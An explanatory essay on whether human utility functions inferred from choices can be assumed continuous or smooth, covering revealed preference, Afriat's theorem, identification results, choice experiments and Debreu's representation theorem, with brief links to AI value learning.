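# Inferring human utility functions from choices, and whether they can be assumed smooth or continuous

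## Preferences, utility, and what "continuous" and "smooth" mean

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use people's choices to infer a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use such functions to predict what people will buy, and some AI researchers hope to give one to a machine as its goal. Nearly all the methods assume that a small change in an outcome, such as one more dollar or one minute less in traffic, makes only a small change in its value. Some things people care about don't seem to work like that, such as whether a tenant has the whole rent or whether a friend keeps a promise. Whether such cases violate the assumption depends on what is supposed to be continuous, and the word has several meanings in this literature.

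### From a ranking to numbers

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, ask readers to imagine a questionnaire about every pair of options. For each pair x and y, a person may answer "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I regard them as equally desirable". A *preference relation* encodes all the answers using "at least as good as". The person prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. Economists also require the relation to be complete, meaning that the person has an answer for every pair, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

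People often fail the second condition. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 36 such questions about nine holiday packages in an online survey, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 respondents answered without a violation. The median respondent ranked 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages inconsistently. A quarter were inconsistent on a set in which two of the three options were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. A preference relation is therefore an idealisation, as is any utility function based on it. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post about AI safety, uses the term "human utility hypothesis" for the more modest claim that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, even though people sometimes hardly seem to pursue goals at all.

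A function u is a utility function for a ranking if x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). With finitely many options, one always exists. You can build it by giving the worst options the number 1, the worst of the rest the number 2, and so on. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this to a cinema with 2,000 seats and a visitor who wants above all to sit far back and, only among seats in the same row, to sit far to the left. Her seats get the numbers 1 to 2,000. This kind of ranking is called a *strict priority*, or lexicographic preference, because no gain on the lesser feature makes up for any loss on the greater. It has a utility function here because the number of seats is finite, but no utility function fits such a ranking when both features can vary by any amount. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures 1-2* present this theorem and the usual solution, which is to assume continuous preferences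 (the economist Gérard Debreu proved the classic result).

Utility is *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers matters. Osborne and Rubinstein give four options the values 5, −1, −1 and −17, but 3, 2, 2 and 1 would do just as well because they put the options in the same order. With *cardinal* utility the differences matter too, so only the zero point and the unit can be changed, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The standard way to give differences a meaning is to look at choices between lotteries. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and *Risk and Uncertainty (Utility, Decision)* notes that a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Suppose a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If she is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility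 is halfway between those of A and C.

### A tenant who needs $1,000

A tenant must have $1,000 by the first of the month or lose her flat. Suppose that with m dollars that day, her utility is m/10,000, plus 1 if m is at least 1,000. An ordinary dollar adds 0.0001, but the last cent of the rent adds a little over 1, as much as ten thousand ordinary dollars. Her utility has a *jump* at $1,000, because reaching that amount adds at least 1 however small the last step is. Gambling theory has a starker precedent in the Dubins–Savage problem, which *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* takes up. There, the gambler's utility is 0 for any fortune below the goal and 1 for any fortune at or above it.

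If the landlord instead accepts part payment and makes the tenant suffer in proportion to what is missing, her utility is m/10,000 + m/1,000 up to $1,000 and m/10,000 + 1 from there on. This function has no jump, but an extra dollar adds 0.0011 to her utility below $1,000 and only 0.0001 above it. The abrupt change of slope is a *kink*. Another landlord might tolerate a shortfall of a few cents, so that the extra 1 arrives gradually between $999 and $1,000, along an S-shaped curve (3t² − 2t³, where t is the number of dollars above 999). The curve is flat at both ends, so it joins the rest of the function without a corner. This utility function is *smooth*, meaning that it has a well-defined slope at every point, although it is very steep between $999 and $1,000.

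| Money | Jump | Steep slope | Kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.990 |
| $999 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.099 |
| $1,000 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| $1,100 | 1.110 | 1.110 | 1.110 |

Closer in, the columns separate:

| Money | Jump | Steep slope | Kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| $999.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.099 |
| $999.50 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 1.099 |
| $999.99 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| $1,000.00 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

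A researcher who knew the tenant's utility exactly, but only at whole dollars, could not tell the jump from the steep slope. Measuring utility at $999.50 and $999.99 would rule out this particular S-curve, but not one that rises entirely within the last hundredth of a cent before $1,000. Any finite set of observations leaves a gap just below $1,000, and a smooth curve can always rise within that gap. The researcher can distinguish the two by assuming a limit on the slope in advance. For example, if she assumes that no cent adds more than 0.02 to utility except at a jump, she can interpret a rise of 1 over the last cent as a jump.

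Noisy data makes the problem worse. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, discuss a test that looks for a break in average birth weight at zero cigarettes a day. They show that models with such a break, or with a very steep slope there, are indistinguishable from smooth ones. Kamat (2015), in *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, considers studies in which a rule switches at a cutoff, such as a test score that decides who attends summer school. Kamat proves that, without restrictions on the curves of average outcomes, a test's chance of detecting a real break is never greater than its worst-case chance of a false alarm. A test that limits false alarms to 5% will therefore detect a real break at most 5% of the time. Bertanha and Moreira point to the same remedy as in the tenant's case, a limit on how fast the averages can change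 on either side of the cutoff. These results are about average outcomes, but the same obstacle applies to utilities.

*Continuity Assumptions*, a post about the pace of AI development, distinguishes a true step from a very steep slope. A commenter objected that progress from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence within 24 hours would effectively be a step. The reply was that on a continuous path, developers with fast enough oversight could still stop partway. Whether a partway point is reachable also seems the right test of whether the difference matters for the tenant. If her utility climbs over a whole dollar, finding 50 cents gets her half the benefit. If it climbs over a hundredth of a cent, nobody can pay her a useful fraction of that amount, so "jump" is a good description.

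All three utility functions rise with every dollar, so they rank sure sums of money in the same way. The plain function v(m) = m gives that ranking too, and it has no jump anywhere. In an exercise Dean sets his economics students in *Homework 2*, utility is the amount rounded down to a whole number. There $0.99 is no better than nothing while $1 is better, so the ranking itself is discontinuous at $1. The jump in the tenant's utility function affects her choices only when she faces risk. With $999 in hand her utility is 0.0999, while a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 0.11. She would stake the whole $999 on that chance, whereas under the kinked function she would refuse.

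### Four things that can be continuous

Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, argue that economics has no single continuity assumption. Economists use different ones as their results require, and sometimes assume one under another name. When inferring what people want, it helps to separate four questions.

**Value as a function of outcomes.** Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B, she also prefers every outcome close enough to A to B. The tenant's preferences violate this. She prefers $1,000 to a coin flip between $1,000 and nothing (expected utility 1.1 against 0.55), but she prefers the coin flip to $999.99.

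**Value as a function of probabilities.** Under the Archimedean axiom, someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when it comes with a small enough chance of something worse. The tenant satisfies this axiom. A lottery that pays $1,000 but leaves her with nothing with probability p has a value of 1.1 × (1 − p), which declines evenly as p grows. Someone else might fail only this condition, by valuing money smoothly but refusing to accept any risk of death, however tiny, for any sum. Uyanik and Khan explain why preferences can satisfy one kind of continuity but not the other. Continuity over outcomes depends on which outcomes count as close to each other, whereas the Archimedean kind needs only a notion of closeness for numbers between 0 and 1.

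**Behaviour as a function of circumstances.** A small change in a person's circumstances often causes a large change in how she acts, even if her values stay fixed and are perfectly smooth. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a treadmill. Speeding up the belt slightly doesn't change the agent's best action if the agent is much faster than the belt, but flips it if the agent is only barely faster.

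Conversely, choices can vary gradually even when utility jumps. Suppose the tenant starts with nothing and each hour of work lowers her utility by 0.005. At any wage between about $4.55 and $50 an hour, her best plan is to earn exactly $1,000 and stop, so her hours fall gradually as the wage rises, from 50 at $20 to a little under 48 at $21. Below about $4.55, the flat is no longer worth the work, and her hours drop suddenly to zero.

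**The mapping from utility functions to behaviour.** Here the world stays fixed while the values, or someone's estimate of them, change. In another example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, an agent's reward is c times its position x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. At nearly every value of c, a small change makes no difference, but the best direction reverses at c = 0.

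*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this problem in general for reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. (In machine learning, a utility function is usually called a *reward function*.) If no reward changes by more than ε, the best total obtainable after any given action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by at most 0.01 changes these totals by at most 0.1. The best totals are therefore continuous in the rewards, but the best action may not be, because the slightest change can break a tie between two actions. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness in the software's choices, known as entropy regularisation, makes the probabilities of the actions change continuously with the rewards, though the software then sometimes takes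 an action that isn't the best.

Many arguments about whether human values are continuous confuse these questions. A worker's sudden resignation, for example, is evidence about behaviour and circumstances, but it doesn't prove a jump in values, because smooth values could produce the same resignation. Similarly, even if reasonable people satisfy the Archimedean axiom, their utility need not be continuous, since the tenant satisfies the axiom and still has a utility function with a jump.

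### Learning from few choices

Economists infer preferences from choices using *revealed preference*, a method Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and took one, the economist infers that it was at least as good for her as the other. Afriat's theorem provides a way to test whether any utility function fits a finite set of purchases. The machine-learning counterpart is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. Researchers often use it only to imitate the person, which at best matches human performance.

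In *value learning*, the AI system is also meant to act on what it learns. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the strongest form, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it, aiming to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Because people make mistakes, many of these methods use noisy choice models, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

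Learning preferences from choices requires some assumption about their shape. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, point out that choosing x over y doesn't exclude indifference between them, so indifference among all options is consistent with any record of choices. They add that without continuity, no finite amount of data supports any meaningful inference.

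Continuity alone is not enough to infer preferences reliably. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject always prefers the larger, and the experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1. Its utility can rise up to the highest fraction asked about, then fall so far that it is lower at 1 than at 0.

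*Preference Identification* fixes this by also assuming that more is never worse. *Recovering utility* (2023) extends the result to choice under uncertainty. If a subject's preferences are continuous and satisfy this assumption, there is a sequence of finite experiments along which any continuous preferences that satisfy it and fit the choices exactly converge to the true ones. In the standard case, the utility function converges too. The theorem does not cover the tenant because her ranking of lotteries is not continuous, although it satisfies the assumption. A learner that considers only continuous preferences will represent her jump as a slope whose steepness depends on how close its questions came to $1,000.

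## How a utility function is built from observed choices

Revealed preference theory began with the study of consumer purchases. A purchase is unusually informative because we can tell from the prices what else the shopper could have bought for the same money. An economist can test whether any reasonable utility function fits a handful of purchases and, if one does, construct it. The standard method always produces a continuous function, even if the shopper's actual preferences are discontinuous.

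### From purchases to a ranking

Suppose a shopper buys apples and bread, where (2, 2) means 2 kilos of apples and 2 of bread. On Monday both cost $1 a kilo, and she buys (2, 2). On Friday apples still cost $1 but bread costs $2, and she buys (2, 1).

| Day | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $4 | $3 | (2, 2) |
| Friday | $6 | $4 | (2, 1) |

On Monday she could have bought Friday's basket, (2, 1), and had a dollar left. She could have spent that dollar on a little more of something and had a basket she liked better than (2, 1). She chose (2, 2) instead, so she must strictly prefer (2, 2) to (2, 1). Friday's purchase adds nothing to this comparison, because she spent $4 that day and (2, 2) would have cost $6.

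*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines two relations between baskets. A basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. It is *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The strict version assumes *local non-satiation*, which means that any region around a basket, however small, contains another basket the shopper likes better. Without this assumption, the money she would have saved by buying the cheaper basket might be worth nothing to her.

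Suppose that on Friday she had instead spent $6 on (0, 3), or 3 kilos of bread and no apples. She could have bought (2, 2) for the same $6, so (0, 3) is revealed preferred to (2, 2). But on Monday she bought (2, 2) when (0, 3) would have cost only $3, so (2, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (0, 3). No locally non-satiated preference fits both purchases.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles of any length in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A weaker axiom, WARP, forbids only cycles between two baskets. With two goods, WARP and GARP are equivalent, but with three or more, three choices can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other. A stricter axiom, SARP, also forbids cycles of different baskets in which each basket cost exactly as much as the one chosen over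 it. Economists use SARP when they assume that the shopper has a single best basket in every situation.

### From a ranking to numbers

The original purchases, (2, 2) on Monday and (2, 1) on Friday, satisfy GARP. To turn them into a utility function, give each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which plays the part of the value of an extra dollar on that day. The numbers must satisfy *Afriat's inequalities*, named after the economist Sydney Afriat. For every pair of purchases s and t,

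uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

In words, a basket that would have cost more on day t may be better than the one she bought, but by at most λₜ per extra dollar. A basket that would have cost less must be worse by at least λₜ per dollar saved.

For this shopper there are two inequalities. Friday's basket was $1 cheaper on Monday, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁. Monday's basket was $2 dearer on Friday, so u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. The numbers u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. Each purchase now sets a ceiling on the utility of every basket (a, b). Monday's ceiling is 1 + (a + b − 4), and Friday's is 0 + (a + 2b − 4). The utility of a basket is the lower of the two:

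U(a, b) = min(a + b − 3, a + 2b − 4).

This works for both choices. Every basket she could afford on Monday has a + b of at most 4, so its utility is at most 1, and (2, 2) reaches 1. Every basket she could afford on Friday has a + 2b of at most 4, so its utility is at most 0, and (2, 1) reaches 0.

The same method works for more purchases, with one ceiling for each. To choose the values of u and λ, Dziewulski and colleagues start with the baskets at the top of the revealed ranking, which get u = 0 and λ = 1. They then work downwards, making each u low enough and each λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities between that basket and those above it. For these two purchases, this gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −1, which produces the same function shifted down by 1.

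The function has a kink at b = 1 because the method builds it out of linear pieces. Bread adds 2 to utility per kilo up to 1 kilo, and 1 per kilo after that. The shopper's own values may have no such kink, since the function a + 2 ln b, which is smooth wherever b is positive, also makes (2, 2) the best basket on Monday and (2, 1) the best on Friday.

The two functions can also give opposite rankings of baskets she has never had to choose between. For example, one basket might hold 4 kilos of apples and 250 grams of bread, and another 1 kilo of apples and 2 kilos of bread. The kinked function ranks the first basket higher (0.5 against 0), but the smooth one ranks the second higher (about 2.4 against about 1.2). An economist who has seen only her choices on Monday and Friday has no grounds for preferring either function.

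### Why purchases cannot refute continuity

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that the following are equivalent for any finite set of purchases at fixed prices per unit:

- some locally non-satiated preference fits them;
- they satisfy GARP;
- Afriat's inequalities have a solution;
- a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them.

(A function is *concave* if a mixture of two baskets is always worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

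No finite set of purchases can show that a shopper's preferences are discontinuous if those preferences are locally non-satiated, meaning that there is always some small improvement she would welcome. Even if her true preferences have jumps or strict priorities, a continuous utility function also fits her purchases.

A shopper with a strict priority for apples cares about bread only when comparing baskets with the same amount of apples. No utility function represents her ranking. But she spends all her money on apples, and so would someone with the utility function K·a + b, where a and b are the amounts of apples and bread, if K were large enough. A dollar spent on apples gives that person K divided by the price of apples in utility, while a dollar spent on bread gives 1 divided by the price of bread. That person therefore buys only apples as long as K exceeds the price of apples divided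 by the price of bread. If apples have never cost more than 20 times as much as bread, K = 21 fits every purchase on record. If they later cost 50 times as much and the shopper still buys only apples, K = 51 fits all her purchases.

A single purchase that includes bread refutes the strict priority, because she could have spent the money on more apples, but no choices she makes can rule out every value of K. An economist can conclude that apples matter at least 50 times as much to her as bread, kilo for kilo, but not that they matter infinitely more.

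Concavity can't be tested with such purchases either, because they never reveal a dislike of mixtures. A shopper who prefers either 4 kilos of apples or 4 kilos of bread to 2 kilos of each will never buy the mixture when prices are equal. Asking her to choose directly between the mixture and each extreme would reveal her dislike, and her answers would rule out a concave utility function. Consistent answers to direct questions can't rule out a continuous one, because they rank only a finite number of baskets, and a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite number of points.

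This reach of Afriat's theorem has one exception, which is people who are indifferent over whole regions. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. Suppose a buyer with $3 likes the tickets to two concerts equally. One day the first ticket costs $3 and the second $2, and she buys the first. Another day the prices are swapped, and she buys the second. Each time she bought the more expensive ticket when the other was a dollar cheaper, which violates GARP. But she made no mistake by her own preferences, since the leftover dollar couldn't buy her anything she wanted.

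This behaviour disappears if the dollar is worth something to her, because she will then always get a given level of satisfaction from concerts as cheaply as she can. Polisson and Quah proved in 2013 that purchases satisfy GARP whenever the buyer also values some good that she can buy in any amount, such as money kept for later. Their result doesn't restrict how she values the goods sold in whole units, so her utility from those goods can have thresholds and jumps.

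A violation of GARP shows that the shopper either didn't choose what was best for her or has a utility function that is flat in places. It isn't evidence that the function is discontinuous, because a shopper who is indifferent between all options has a constant utility function, which is continuous and fits any purchases.

### When purchases rule out a smooth utility

Observed choices can show that a utility function is not differentiable. Suppose a shopper with $4 buys two units each of apples and bread when both cost $1 per unit, then buys the same basket with $6 when bread costs $2. Her choices satisfy GARP and SARP because a violation requires at least two different baskets.

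If her utility were smooth, then at (2, 2) the value of a little more bread divided by the value of a little more apple would have to equal the ratio of their prices. Otherwise she could do better by moving a few cents from one to the other. The price ratio is 1 in the first purchase and 2 in the second, but a smooth function has only one ratio of values at each point. (This assumes that at least one of the goods has some marginal value there, which is true if utility is concave and strictly increasing.) A function with a kink can fit both purchases. One example is min(a + b − 4, a + 2b − 6), which has a kink at 2 kilos of bread.

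Dziewulski and colleagues survey results by Chiappori and Rochet (1987) and Matzkin and Richter (1991) on when a smooth utility function fits the purchases. If the purchases satisfy SARP and the shopper never buys the same basket at different relative prices, then some strictly increasing, strictly concave and infinitely differentiable utility function fits. When every basket contains some of every good, the condition is also necessary for such a function. It isn't necessary when some baskets leave a good out; for example, someone with the smooth utility 3a + b buys only apples at both of the prices above.

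So differentiability can be tested in principle, but only with exact data. Suppose the value of an extra kilo of bread, measured in apples, falls smoothly from just above 2 to just below 1 as her bread goes from 1.99 to 2.01 kilos. She would then buy between 1.99 and 2.01 kilos at either price. A shopkeeper who weighs to the nearest 100 grams would write down (2, 2) both times.

An apparent kink may also come from a jump. Suppose the shopper is making a bread pudding that needs at least 2 kilos of bread. Her utility is a + b/2, plus 10 if she has at least 2 kilos of bread. She too will buy (2, 2) on both occasions, because she buys just enough bread for the pudding and spends the rest of her money on apples. If she comes back with only $3 when bread costs $2, she can't afford enough bread for the pudding, so she buys 3 kilos of apples. The continuous function in the last example, min(a +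 b − 4, a + 2b − 6), fits all three purchases. The economist would be right that her utility isn't smooth at 2 kilos of bread, but couldn't tell from these purchases that it jumps there.

Requiring smooth demand is different from requiring smooth utility. Lee and Wong showed in 2005 that SARP alone guarantees a continuous utility function under which purchases vary smoothly with prices and income. The shopper who bought (2, 2) twice satisfies SARP, so a smooth demand function fits her purchases, even though no smooth, concave and strictly increasing utility function does.

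### What more data buys

Passing the GARP test on a few purchases is only weak evidence that a shopper is rational. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare ten consistent shopping trips to a ten-question multiple-choice exam that a student passes by guessing. They calculate how many purchases an economist would need to detect, with a given probability, a shopper whose behaviour is at least a distance ε from that of any rational shopper. A finite number is enough if budgets are drawn at random and demand is *Lipschitz*, which means that a change in prices or income changes the basket by at most a fixed multiple L of that change.

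The number is large. With three goods, halving ε multiplies the leading term in their formula by about 64, before a further logarithmic factor. The economist also has to know L. The theorems are presented mainly as proofs of what finite data can establish in principle.

The Lipschitz assumption here applies to behaviour and is stronger than continuity of preferences. The pudding maker violates it because, when bread costs $2, she spends a budget of $3.99 entirely on apples but a budget of $4 entirely on bread. The shopper with utility 3a + b also violates it, although her utility is smooth, because she switches from all apples to all bread when the price of bread falls below a third of the price of apples.

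Chambers and colleagues study the broader problem of when estimates converge to a person's true preference. In their setup, an experimenter offers the person pairs of options, one pair at a time, and looks for a preference that fits all the answers so far. Usually many preferences fit, and she may pick any that belongs to a set she declared admissible in advance. For options such as baskets of goods, three conditions ensure that which one she picks makes no difference in the long run.

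The experimenter must choose a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually ask about every pair in that set.

Admissible preferences must also be *locally strict*. If x is at least as good as y, then there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This rules out regions of indifference like the ticket buyer's, where a person's choices don't show what she prefers.

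Finally, the admissible set must be closed, so that a sequence of admissible preferences can't converge to one outside the set. Without this condition, the result fails. For any preference the person might have and any sequence of questions, there are locally strict preferences that fit every answer so far but approach complete indifference as the answers accumulate. For baskets of goods, the experimenter can get a suitable set by admitting continuous preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and for which more of every good is strictly better. Requiring full transitivity would not, in general, give a closed set, so she has to admit some intransitive preferences.

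Under these conditions, if at least one admissible preference fits the answers at each stage, the researcher can pick any one that fits, and her picks will converge to the same preference whichever ones she chooses. If the person has been choosing according to an admissible preference, the limit is that preference.

Chambers and colleagues define a preference as a continuous relation, so they assume continuity before any of the three conditions. Continuity allows answers about some options to settle the ranking of others. A theorem in *Recovering utility* makes this precise for the uncertain payoffs studied there. If two continuous and transitive preferences agree on a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option, they agree everywhere. Without continuity, the experimenter could know the person's ranking of every basket measured in whole grams, or in any fractions of a gram,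 and still know nothing for sure about a basket in between.

The premise is false for the shopper with a strict priority for apples. After any finite number of answers, K·a + b still fits her choices for some K, so an admissible preference always exists and the theorem guarantees convergence. But as she chooses between ever smaller amounts of apples and large amounts of bread, K has to grow without bound, and the estimates converge to a preference that ranks baskets by apples alone. Her choices never contradict this limit, but it is wrong because she always wants more bread when the apples are equal. Someone who relied on it would see no reason to give her any bread.

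This error seems more serious than turning the tenant's jump into a steep slope, which gets the important amount roughly right. Here the learner loses a whole category of things the person cares about, though only in the limit. Each estimate before that can still correctly reflect how bread affected every choice she has made.

Estimated utility functions may not converge to a correct one, even when the rankings they give converge to the right ranking. *Recovering utility* gives an example that, in essence, takes a correct utility function v and reports 1 + v/k after k answers. Each report ranks all the options correctly, but the reports converge to the constant 1, which gives every option the same utility. For the standard theories of choice under uncertainty, the economist can prevent this by setting the utility of the lowest monetary payoff to 0 and that of the highest to 1.

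### How consistent people are

All of this assumes that people's choices satisfy GARP, or nearly do. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA. Each student made 50 choices, each time dividing a budget among three securities. Each security paid one token if its own state occurred and nothing otherwise, and the three states were equally likely. The computer drew the prices at random, and the student clicked on a point in a three-dimensional picture of the affordable combinations. At the end the computer picked one of the 50 rounds and paid the student according to it.

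GARP applies directly because the three securities count as three goods. Only 27 students (16.1%) satisfied it perfectly, and the median student had 7 cycles. Counting cycles exaggerates small slips, so Dembo and colleagues rely on a score that Afriat proposed. The score is the largest fraction e for which no cycles remain when each chosen combination is compared only with those costing at most e times the budget. A score of 0.95 means the student's choices fit a utility function if you allow her to waste up to 5% of her money each time. The median was just under 0.97, and 63.1% of students scored above 0.95. One in twenty scored about 0.79 or less.

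The ticket buyer would score two thirds, because each time she spent $3 when the other ticket cost $2. So a low score doesn't always mean bad choices. But flat stretches are an unlikely explanation in this experiment, since every token was worth money.

With three securities, the experiment could also show what kind of inconsistency people's choices had. Some theories of choice that keep completeness but drop transitivity can explain cycles of three or more choices, as long as no two choices conflict directly. They can't explain the inconsistencies found here, because every student who violated GARP also violated WARP, which means that at least two of their choices conflicted directly.

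Scores were lower on a stricter test, in which the utility function also had to rule out errors such as overpaying for the same odds of each payoff. Since the states are equally likely, swapping the amounts between two securities leaves those odds unchanged, so a student who buys fewer tokens of the cheaper security is overpaying. No student completely avoided this and related errors, and only 28.0% scored above 0.95 on this test. Requiring expected utility as well reduced that share to 16.1%. For 85.1% of students, the shortfall from perfect consistency on the stricter test was larger than the further loss from requiring expected utility. The best-known alternatives to expected utility relax only that last requirement, so they could improve the fit only a little for most of these students.

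These scores measure how far people's choices are from fitting a continuous, increasing utility function. By Afriat's reasoning, the choices are equally far from fitting any locally non-satiated preference. The pudding maker would get a perfect score. High scores therefore support the use of utility functions, but neither high nor low scores are evidence about whether those functions are continuous.

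Whether inconsistencies are errors is a separate matter, and economists disagree about it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, describe three lotteries for which a cycle might make sense. The payoffs depend on which of three states occurs:

| Lottery | State 1 (40%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
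| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose B over A to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, C over B to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. These choices form a cycle, and she might stand by all three.

In the experiment, held in Bonn in 2022, 237 people first decided for each of four axioms, including transitivity, whether to have their choices made according to it. They then made 20 choices between lotteries. Afterwards they saw their choices next to those each axiom implied, and could change their choices, their view of the axiom, or both. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and corrected her choices to fit, and as intended if she ended up rejecting the axiom and kept violating it.

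Across the four axioms, nearly 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional. For transitivity, the share was 73%. The headline figure, that 52% of people intentionally rejected at least one axiom, excludes the more than half of participants whose behaviour was hard to classify. Of all 237 participants, about 23% violated axioms only intentionally, 11% only by mistake, and 11% not at all.

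The lotteries were chosen to tempt people into violations, so these figures are weak evidence of how common violations are in ordinary life. The share of intended violations drops to 43% among people who had endorsed transitivity at the start. In an earlier experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) looked only at people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, and found that most of these violations were mistakes.

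How lotteries are presented also affects whether people violate the axioms. One axiom forbids choosing a lottery that offers worse odds at every level of payoff. In the main experiment, 52% of people violated it at least once, but none of another 112 people did when they saw each lottery's payoffs listed in increasing order. However, violations of transitivity rose from 28% to 45% with that format, and most of the clear cases were still intended.

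An economist who thinks a cycle is a mistake can keep the utility function and treat the deviation as noise. If the cycle reflects the person's real preferences, no utility function over A, B and C, continuous or not, fits those choices, because the appeal of each lottery depends on which other lottery it is compared with. The economist could describe the outcomes more finely, so that €5 counts as a worse outcome when €14 was on offer. That might restore a consistent ranking, but the economist would first have to find out which comparisons the person cares about, and a record of choices can fit many different answers.

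## What continuity over outcomes adds

In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved the theorem linking continuity to the existence of a utility function. As *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay on valuing indivisible goods, roughly puts it, if the options form a connected set of quantities, a complete and transitive ranking of them has a continuous utility function if and only if the ranking is continuous.

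A set is *connected* if it is all in one piece. More exactly, it cannot be split into two non-empty parts so that every point has some region around it free of points from the other part. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, small enough changes to either one leave A better.

### What each premise does

The theorem is easiest to follow in the special case where more of every good is better. Uyanik and Khan credit this case to the economist Herman Wold, who proved it in the 1940s. For example, a balanced basket with t kilos each of apples and bread is worse than a basket with 3 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of bread when t is small, and better when t is large.

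Completeness means that the basket can be compared with the balanced basket at every t. Continuity rules out a direct switch from "worse" to "better". If the balanced basket at the switching point were worse, slightly larger ones would be worse too, and if it were better, slightly smaller ones would be better too, so the two baskets must be equally good there. Connectedness guarantees that a balanced basket exists at the switching point. If goods were sold only in whole kilos, that point could fall between two baskets. The value of t at the switching point serves as the basket's utility, and transitivity ensures that these numbers rank any two baskets correctly.

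Debreu dropped the condition that more is better. A utility function can still be built using the baskets whose amounts are all fractions. There are infinitely many of these, but they can be numbered first, second, third and so on. If the ranking is continuous, then whenever x is better than y, some numbered basket is worse than x and better than y. Each basket gets 1/2 if it is better than the first numbered basket, plus 1/4 if it is better than the second, plus 1/8 for the third, and so on. Then x gets a higher total than y, because the numbered basket between them counts for x and not for y. This function can have jumps that the ranking doesn't require. Removing them was the hard part, and Debreu didn't publish a full proof of that step until 1964.

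The numbered list matters more than continuity here. A ranking has a utility function if and only if some list of options, numbered in this way, contains, for every x better than y, an option no better than x and no worse than y. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) cites this condition, which is due to Birkhoff and Debreu. Continuity is one way to guarantee such a list.

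### Why a strict priority can lack a utility function

The shopper with a strict priority for apples has no such list. Suppose she had a utility function u(a, b), where a is the number of kilos of apples and b the number of kilos of bread.

1. She likes bread when the apples are equal, so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0) for every a. Some fraction lies between the two numbers. Pick one and call it r(a).
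2. If a′ is greater than a, she prefers a′ kilos of apples with no bread to a kilos with bread. So r(a′) > u(a′, 0) > u(a, 1) > r(a).
3. Every amount of apples therefore has a fraction of its own. But fractions can be numbered first, second, third and so on, while Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. There aren't enough fractions, so u doesn't exist.

The function would need a separate gap at every amount of apples to make room for the value of the bread, and the number line can't hold that many gaps. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* gives this proof for a woman who puts money before leisure. Only the higher good has to be divisible, because the proof uses only two amounts of bread. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, also gives an example in which the lower good has only two levels.

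The problem does not arise if the higher good comes in whole units. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* describes a man who cares first about how many children he has and only then about money. With c children and y dollars, his utility can be c + y/(1 + y). The second term is always less than 1, so one child and a million dollars give about 1.999999, while two children and no money give 2. His priority is as strict as the shopper's, but his preferences are continuous because any outcome close enough to "two children and $500" includes two children.

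The shopper would also have a utility function if she could buy apples only in whole grams. The impossibility arises from modeling quantities as infinitely divisible.

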